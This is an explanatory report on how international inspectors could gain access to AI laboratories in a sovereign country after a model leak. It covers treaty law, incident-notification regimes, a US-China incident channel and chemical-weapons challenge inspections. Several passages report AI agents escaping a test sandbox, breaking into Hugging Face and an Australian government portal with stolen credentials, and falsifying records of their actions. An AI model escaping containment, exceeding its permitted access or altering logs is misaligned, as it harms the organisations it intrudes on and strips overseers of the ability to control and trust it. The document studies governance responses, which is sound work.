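# International inspection of AI facilities after a reported leak: how access to a sovereign country is requested, refused and granted

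## What a leak is, and why a foreign inspector needs permission to enter

In an international inspection of an AI facility, staff of an international body visit a laboratory, office or data centre that builds, stores or runs AI models. They come to find out what happened there and whether the operator's account is accurate. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked this way for decades, but for AI such inspections are still largely a proposal. One event that would prompt a request for inspection is a leak, in which a model's files, or the running model itself, leave the control of the company that developed it.

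If a model is reported to have escaped a laboratory's control, a foreign government or an international agency may ask to send a team to the laboratory. The host government then has to decide whether to let the team in, and may itself know little about what went wrong. The laboratory is probably private property full of commercial secrets, and some of its work may be for the armed forces. Under international law, the host government has to let the team in only if it has agreed to do so or if the UN Security Council has ordered it.

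In July 2026, a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders called for an independent investigation, supported by outside auditors, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). The coalition made the request in a letter to the American government, which could order an inquiry on its own territory.

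### Four ways for a model to get out

Theft is the most familiar kind of leak. An outsider breaks into the developer's systems and copies the files. In a partial example from early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of staff discussions about the company's technology. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker had not reached the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could expect to stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. He thought companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to hold off a hostile state. A government will be slow to admit foreign inspectors to a building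 that its intelligence agencies help to guard.

In an insider release, someone who already has lawful access to a model passes it on, so no break-in is needed. In January 2024, for example, an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral put a Mistral model online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days.

Sometimes the developer publishes the files by mistake. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft researchers had posted a link to share some image-recognition models. The link also gave access to 38 terabytes of internal files, including passwords and backups of two employees' computers. The same mistake could expose a model that a company meant to keep private.

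Finally, a model can act outside its developer's test environment without a human stealing it. Developers test risky abilities in a sandbox, a set of computers that they have tried to close off from the outside world. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped such a sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. The models were running as agents, copies that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for Foreign Affairs, says there were about 1,200 of these agents and that they found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. OpenAI took several days to notice, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN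 #78*. The news led Anthropic to check its own past tests, which showed that several of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting in April.

An incident in Australia is more instructive for a foreign government than either of these. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. Australia could examine its own portal, but a foreign company owned the machines that ran the agent and employed the people who had started it.

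In a case like that one, the model's files may never move. The agent acts over the network while the model keeps running on the developer's machines, so the developer can switch it off once somebody notices. After a theft, an insider release or a mistaken publication, a working copy is on someone else's computer, and the developer cannot switch it off.

### Why a copy leaves no gap

The most important files hold the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and copy it again. Biometric Update notes that nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control. For example, in March 2023, Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had shared with approved researchers, appeared on a public message board about a week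 after its release. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count the uranium a plant holds, compare the result with the plant's records and treat a shortfall as evidence that material has been removed. When someone steals a file by copying it, the original stays in place unchanged and the company can go on using it, so an inspector who checked the storage system afterward would find nothing missing.

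A thief could carry a stolen model on a portable drive. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Sending it over a steady connection of one gigabit per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours.

The evidence that remains at the site is indirect, such as access logs, records of network traffic and the memories of staff. The developer holds nearly all of it, which is a good reason to visit but also a reason for caution about what a visit can achieve. A thief with enough access can edit a log, and according to Trager, so could OpenAI's agents.

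Belfield defends the comparison with nuclear inspection on other grounds. The most capable models require enormous, expensive sites and chips that very few companies can make. He points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59. Large AI facilities are therefore hard to hide. This is a strong argument for inspections that look for secret training of new models, but a much weaker one for an inspection after a leak, when the laboratory's location is already known and the leaked copy could be anywhere.

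### Territory and consent

Foreign inspectors cannot simply turn up, because a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The classic authority is the Lotus case, decided in September 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the Lotus, a French steamer, struck a Turkish collier on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey put the French officer of the watch on trial, and France objected. The court found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. Turkey won because it had acted against the officer on Turkish soil; it could not have sent police to France to arrest him. Lawyers still dispute much of the court's reasoning, but the rule against exercising power on another state's territory without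 permission is settled.

Inspectors exercise power in this sense when they enter a building, copy logs and question employees, whether or not the owner agrees. They need a rule that permits this, and working for an international body does not give them one.

A later case comes closer to the situation after a leak. In October 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The judges also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by going in to collect the evidence, even though its complaint was justified. But because Albania alone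 controlled the area, the court let Britain prove its case from circumstantial evidence.

A government reluctant to admit inspectors is likely to invoke two provisions of the UN Charter. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace. The reluctant government will argue that a laboratory accident is a domestic matter. A government whose files a runaway AI agent has just opened will disagree, and it has a decent case, since the Permanent Court of International Justice observed in 1923 that the limits of domestic jurisdiction depend on how international relations develop. If it wins that argument, the UN may take up the matter, but inspectors still won't have access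 to the laboratory.

A treaty can give foreign inspectors access, but only in countries that have joined it. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. If ninety countries founded an AI inspectorate, their treaty would give its inspectors no right to enter a laboratory in a country that had not joined.

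### Three lawful routes

An inspector can therefore enter lawfully in one of three ways. The state may have agreed by treaty to admit inspectors. It may invite a team after the leak, on whatever terms it chooses. Or the Security Council may decide under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that the state must admit them, as it did with Iraq in 1991. Article 25 of the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out such a decision.

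Inspection by treaty and inspection by invitation both require the state's consent, but the state gives it at different times. When a government signs a treaty, it does not yet know whether it will later have a leak to explain. If it is instead asked to invite inspectors in the week after a leak, it has a much better idea of what they might find, and it can refuse without breaking any promise.

Only the Security Council can order an inspection without the host country's consent. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote in July 2026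 that production of the most advanced AI was concentrated in the United States and China. If he is right, the Council can order inspections in most countries, but the two leading producers of advanced AI can block inspections on their own territory.

### What exists in late 2026

As far as public accounts show, no international body had a right to enter AI facilities in early December 2026. Accascina said that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and reports on it. The panel published its first global assessment in July and called the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. UN members also hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the European Union's *Global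 Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), and meets again in May 2027.

National bodies do the hands-on testing of AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models under voluntary agreements with the developers. Ten such institutes and offices, including the European Commission's, formed a network in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. These agreements give testers a model to examine, but not free access to the developer's building after an accident.

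Even when companies are willing to give access, the host government can prevent it. In October the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). In June the American government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. International inspectors are mostly foreign nationals too, and a similar order could stop them from examining a model even after they had entered the facility.

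China proposed the newest intergovernmental organisation in the field, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Governments signed the agreement on the organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The number of signatories has grown from 29 to 38. In November China became the first of them to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. A Russian summary, Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, lists cooperative tasks such as sharing technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research, but not inspection.

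Other arrangements made in the past few months are voluntary or concern something else. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that ten states led by the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November and agreed to set up working groups. A French-led declaration commits governments and companies to early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the Ottawa law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau, who expects little from it without regulators to follow up. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Six American companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by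 2027* (2026), but hiring auditors does not give foreign governments access.

The European Commission comes closest to an outside authority that demands answers. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It can do this because it regulates a market where both companies sell, but that gives it no right to enter a building in California.

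Calls for stronger measures have come from several sides. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of security incidents. Developers would report every containment failure to it, and the reports would eventually become public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories also want developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and they consider voluntary promises insufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures.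 This is a fair objection to talk of extinction, but it is a rather weak argument against investigating accidents, because accident investigators mostly study engineering failures.

Neither Reuters nor Nichols mentions a right to enter premises among the letter's demands. Without that right, a registry depends on what developers choose to submit. Three weeks earlier, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had gone a little further by asking UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a global framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI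 risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The most detailed plan for inspectors with a right of entry is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency.

Despite this, the American president, Donald Trump, vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Trager sees little hope at present that the United States and China will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, so he proposes an international standards body modelled on the boards that oversee global finance. If a model leaked from an American or Chinese laboratory tomorrow, foreign inspectors would have no treaty to rely on and would probably face a veto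 in the Security Council, so they would have to wait for the host government to invite them.

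## How news of a leak reaches other governments

Seismographs can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but no foreign instrument can detect the copying of a file, so the first report of a leak will come from a person or an organisation. Most of those who could report a leak have something to gain or lose by doing so. A government that requests an inspection based on a false report gives the host a good excuse to refuse, and probably to refuse the next request too.

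### Where the first report comes from

The developer knows the most about its own leak. When it admits to one, other governments can usually believe that something happened, because the admission drives away customers and attracts regulators. They have less reason to trust its account of how much got out, or to expect prompt notice. In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told staff about the break-in to the company's messaging system, but not the public or the FBI. They thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders learned of the break-in fifteen months later. A company can also be honestly mistaken, because its first account may rest on logs that an intruder or an AI agent has altered.

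Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Because the agreement is between companies, a rival developer may well hear of a leak before any foreign ministry does.

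A victim abroad can show from its server records that somebody broke in, when, and which files they opened, but it often cannot tell who did it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered an attack, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In those four days, a government that wanted to inspect the source of the attack would not have known which country to ask. Attackers can also plant false traces. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea carried marks copied from North Korean hackers' work, but two years later American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

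A whistleblower can supply names, dates and internal documents. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave The Sunday Times dozens of photographs from inside it, and the paper had nuclear scientists check them before it published. An insider's account is much weaker evidence without documents. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The United States presented his claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and in 2011 he admitted he had made them up. An honest employee of an AI company can also mislead, because few employees see the whole of an incident.

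The law also encourages whistleblowers to go to their own government. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not protect an employee who calls a foreign embassy.

Intelligence agencies may learn of a leak that the developer has hidden or has not yet noticed. But a state rarely explains how it got such information, especially if its own hackers were inside the developer's network, so other governments cannot check it. Before the Iraq war, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear plants, documents that seemed to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks, the agency's experts compared them with genuine letters from Niger's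 government and found that they were forgeries. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council so on 7 March 2003. A forged server log would be harder to expose, because the developer holds the only genuine version. The United States and China have plenty of motive for such a forgery. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) points out that accusations of AI theft already form the background to any safety talks between them.

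The model itself may also appear online. This is the strongest evidence of a leak, since anyone can download the files and run them. But an outsider cannot easily prove whose model it is, because the checks require the original, which only the developer has. The developer can compute a hash of its own file, a short string of characters that in practice only an identical file will produce, and compare it with the hash of the posted copy. If the poster has compressed the model or trained it further, the hashes will differ, and the developer has to compare the two sets of weights directly.

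Asking a model what it is does not establish where it came from. In December 2024 users found that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often identified itself as ChatGPT. The most likely reason is that its training data included text written by ChatGPT, which is different from a theft of OpenAI's weights. Even a genuine copy does not show whether a thief, an employee or a careless engineer was responsible for the leak. To find out, a foreign government will have to ask the developer or the state where the developer is based.

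### Two agreements that oblige states to warn others

States have dealt with hidden accidents before. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and the Swedes at first suspected a fault at their own plant. Moscow acknowledged the accident only that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Within five months governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force on 27 October 1986.

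Under the convention, the state where an accident happens must first judge whether radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, and could cross a border in quantities that matter for another country's safety. If so, it must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It first reports the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place, and the IAEA passes this on to other states. The accident state then sends fuller data as they come in, such as the likely cause, the quantity released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken outside the plant. If an affected country asks for more, the accident state must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable".

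The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours, and the government responsible for reporting an accident, which has the most reason to stay silent, is the first to judge whether it must be reported. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said that they would report those as well. The convention gives neither other states nor the IAEA a right to inspect the site. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant stands. Russia denied that there had been an accident at Mayak, and no state has reported one under the convention. Neighbouring states had measurements as evidence of a release, but they would have none if AI model weights were stolen without any outward sign.

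The International Health Regulations, which bind members of the World Health Organization (WHO), are stricter. A government must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours of hearing of it. It asks four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment, through an office that it keeps reachable at all times.

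The regulations also cover cases that a government does not report. WHO may act on reports from the press, from doctors or from another country, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them. The state must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours and give what information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the danger, which can include support on site. If the state declines and the risk is grave enough, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

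In practice the process is slower. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January. The International Health Regulations gave WHO no right to send anyone, and the mission that reached Wuhan a year later went with China's agreement.

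Of the two agreements, the health regulations are the better template for AI. Their most useful feature is the request for verification, because it lets an international body act on a rumour and obliges the state to respond within a day. The state can still lie, but its dated, official reply is then on record, and other governments can hold it against the state if a copy of the leaked model surfaces later. No AI law or agreement in force in late 2026 gives an international body this power to request verification.

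### What AI developers must report, and to whom

Existing AI rules require companies to report incidents to a regulator, which may keep the reports confidential. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory must make its first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach. The code explicitly counts the removal of model weights as such a breach, even if the model copies itself out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined to. The Commission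 can demand documents after receiving a report, but a government outside the EU has no right to see the report.

California's SB 53 sets a longer reporting deadline and has a narrower trigger. It counts stolen weights or loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if the event leads to death or bodily injury. A developer therefore need not report a theft under that heading if nobody has yet been harmed. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the law as requiring reports of both events, which is only partly true. A separate provision, closer to the events of July 2026, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

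A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a reportable incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The state may forward reports to the federal government, and the public cannot obtain them under California's records law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows about 72 hours for reporting, according to GCSP. No law requires California officials to tell the federal government about a leak, or federal officials to tell other governments, so the news reaches a foreign government by this route only if both choose to pass it on.

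### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started work on the second of those steps. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security but not chip export controls, and Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. They had met in Beijing in May and had held three meetings by the end of November, and a fourth should follow at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

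After the Washington meeting, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes AI. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the notification system as something Washington was going to propose. The two leaders had evidently agreed to a channel without settling how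 it would work.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried long extracts). The channel would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A stolen or runaway model would qualify under that description if the government concerned thought it serious enough. Bessent set no threshold or deadline for these alerts.

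Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting seems to have added little to the channel. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of these accounts mentions that the channel had opened.

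Specialists disagree about what a US-China AI incident channel should carry. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Stolen weights that nobody has used yet would meet neither test, although a warning would be most useful at that stage.

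Other proposals are more modest. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue informed by the maritime safety talks between the American and Chinese armed forces. It argues that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, has worked on a light but formal system for reporting incidents and sharing information, which Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes.

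Neither design would make a government answer a call. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks calls on an AI hotline could go unanswered too (*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, sees Beijing's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that it would close itself off after a major AI incident rather than share what had happened (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*).

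A more basic problem is that a government cannot pass on what its own companies are not required to tell it. Lizzi C. Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, who works on AI policy, raise this in a Project Syndicate commentary published in Spanish as *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and two bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to inform a regulator. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new government body, is designing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator and cannot require companies to use them.

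According to Lee and Hedlin, China's difficulty is expertise. Its government has wide authority over technology companies but divides oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Lee and Hedlin want binding rules on testing and outside audits in the United States, and in China a clearer link between the agencies with authority and the experts who could use it.

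The argument holds for the United States, where California's law fills the gap only partly. It is weaker for China, which since November 2025 has required serious network breaches to be reported to the authorities within hours. Beijing may well hear of a theft quickly, even if its officials struggle to judge how dangerous the stolen model is. Triolo makes the same point in more practical terms, saying that each country first needs a domestic duty to report and that the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

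### The Medicare case

When no agreed system exists, news of an incident can take months to reach the affected government. In 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government in Canberra on 10 September. A hearing in Sydney took up the incident on 6 October.

Twelve weeks passed between the access and the notice. OpenAI did not know about the access for at least the first six weeks, so a duty to report would not have helped during that time. The notice came 10 to 40 days after the discovery, depending on when in August OpenAI made it. Even 10 days is twice the five days that the European code allows for a serious breach. It would be within California's 15-day limit, if SB 53 applied to an incident in which nobody was hurt.

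Australia has limited powers to demand more information. Its rules on reporting data breaches apply to the organisation that holds the data, not the company whose software accessed it. Its privacy commissioner can require documents from foreign companies that do business in Australia, but has less to investigate because the government found that the agent reached no sensitive personal data. Unauthorised access to protected data is a crime under Australian law even when the person responsible is overseas, but prosecutors would have to prove that somebody intended it, which is hard when an agent acted without instructions.

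Australian authorities also have difficulty getting evidence, because OpenAI's records of the agent are presumably in the United States. Since January 2024, an agreement between the two countries has let Australian authorities send orders for electronic data directly to American service providers. They may use it only for crimes that carry at least three years in prison, and an order may not target an American company. Australia can also ask the US Justice Department for help under an older treaty on mutual legal assistance. This could obtain OpenAI's own logs through an American court, but it usually takes months, and the US government may refuse if it thinks its essential interests are at stake.

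The Australian government can make OpenAI's access to government contracts depend on full answers to its questions, and a parliamentary committee can summon the company's staff if they are in Australia. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to cooperate with a friendly government that buys AI services, but a small country that buys little would get less cooperation.

Australia could also ask the American government to investigate and share its findings, which it could do without letting any Australians into the laboratory. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The United States presumably did not know about the agent in June, but it could no longer claim ignorance by the end of September, after the Australian prime minister had publicly confirmed the access.

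## How existing agencies ask to inspect inside a country

International inspectors can usually insist on entry only when they have some reason to think that a government has broken a treaty. Under the separate rules for accidents, the government must warn other countries and may ask them for help, but nobody can send a team without that government's consent. An AI leak might be a treaty breach, an accident or neither, and which it is would largely determine whether inspectors could demand entry or would have to wait for an invitation.

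### Breaches and accidents

The treaties allow these inspections only for narrow purposes. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, only to settle doubts about whether another member is complying. Inspectors under the nuclear test ban treaty may look only for evidence of a nuclear explosion that violated the treaty and, if possible, of who set it off. In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. If that happened today, no government could use a challenge inspection to find out why, because such a leak doesn't break the rules on chemical weapons.

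In September 1986, governments adopted a convention on assistance in nuclear accidents, together with the notification convention. A country that needs help may ask other members or the IAEA for it. That country stays in charge of the operation on its territory, and the convention gives nobody a right to enter uninvited.

An accident can also expose a breach. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected, correctly, that the laboratory was working on weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no inspectors. It only lets members complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible.

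The escape of OpenAI's models from their sandbox in July 2026 looks like an accident. If a country secretly trained a model that a treaty banned and then lost control of it, the leak would be evidence of a breach. When foreign hackers steal a model's weights, the theft is hard to call an accident, but the host government has not broken a promise. It is the victim of a crime and may well resent an inspection request that treats it as a suspect.

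No arms control treaty currently requires governments to keep AI models secure, so a leak does not violate one. A future treaty could prohibit leaving weights badly protected or concealing their theft. Inspectors could then respond to most leaks, but the requesting state would have to accuse the host of violating the treaty, which many governments would hesitate to do to an ally or a large trading partner.

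### A challenge inspection for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has an Executive Council of 41 member governments and a Director-General who runs the staff. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member ask for an inspection of any place on another member's territory or under that member's control.

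A government with doubts about another should first ask it to explain, if possible. The other government has ten days to answer. The government with doubts can also ask through the OPCW's Council, which may call on experts to study an inadequate answer. None of these steps is compulsory, so a government in a hurry can skip them. Two governments may also arrange an inspection between themselves without involving the OPCW. After an AI leak, a country on good terms with the host would probably prefer that.

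In its formal request, a state has to name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the kind of site, the rule that the country may have broken and the information that led to the suspicion. The requesting state doesn't have to prove anything at this stage. It can give the exact location later, as long as the Director-General receives it in time to give the inspected state 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival.

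The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request. To stop it, three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of the 41, must vote against the inspection because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. The two governments concerned may not vote. The Director-General's staff keep preparing while the Council deliberates.

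*Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the convention published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable after the inspectors land. By then, the requesting state has already drawn a perimeter around the site, at least ten metres outside any building. If the inspected state accepts this perimeter, it must bring the inspectors there within 36 hours of their landing. If it objects, it proposes a wider perimeter within the first 24 hours and takes them there instead. The two sides may then negotiate for another 72 hours. If they have not agreed by then, the wider perimeter becomes final.

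The inspected state can't use this argument to keep the team outside indefinitely. It must give some access inside the original line within 108 hours of the landing, which in this example is midnight on Friday. The inspection may then last 84 hours, until about noon on the following Tuesday, or longer if the inspected state agrees. The process is much quicker at most kinds of plant that a country has already declared to the OPCW. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and access follows a briefing of no more than three hours.

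Five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' first entry to an undeclared site. To limit what is removed before then, the inspected state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's landing. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they watch the exits and may check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. These rules suit a chemical plant, where the equipment is heavy and traces of a banned substance can survive a hasty clean-up. At an AI laboratory, an employee could carry a drive past the inspectors in a pocket or delete the access logs from home. An AI treaty with the same timetable would also have to require the operator to preserve its logs from the moment the government receives notice.

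The building may also be in a different country from the developer. If an American company kept a model in a data centre in a Gulf state, a request based on the chemical rules would go to that state. Inspectors would need a second request, to the United States, to question engineers in California.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the timetable would work against a government determined to obstruct it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites.

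### Special inspections and complementary access

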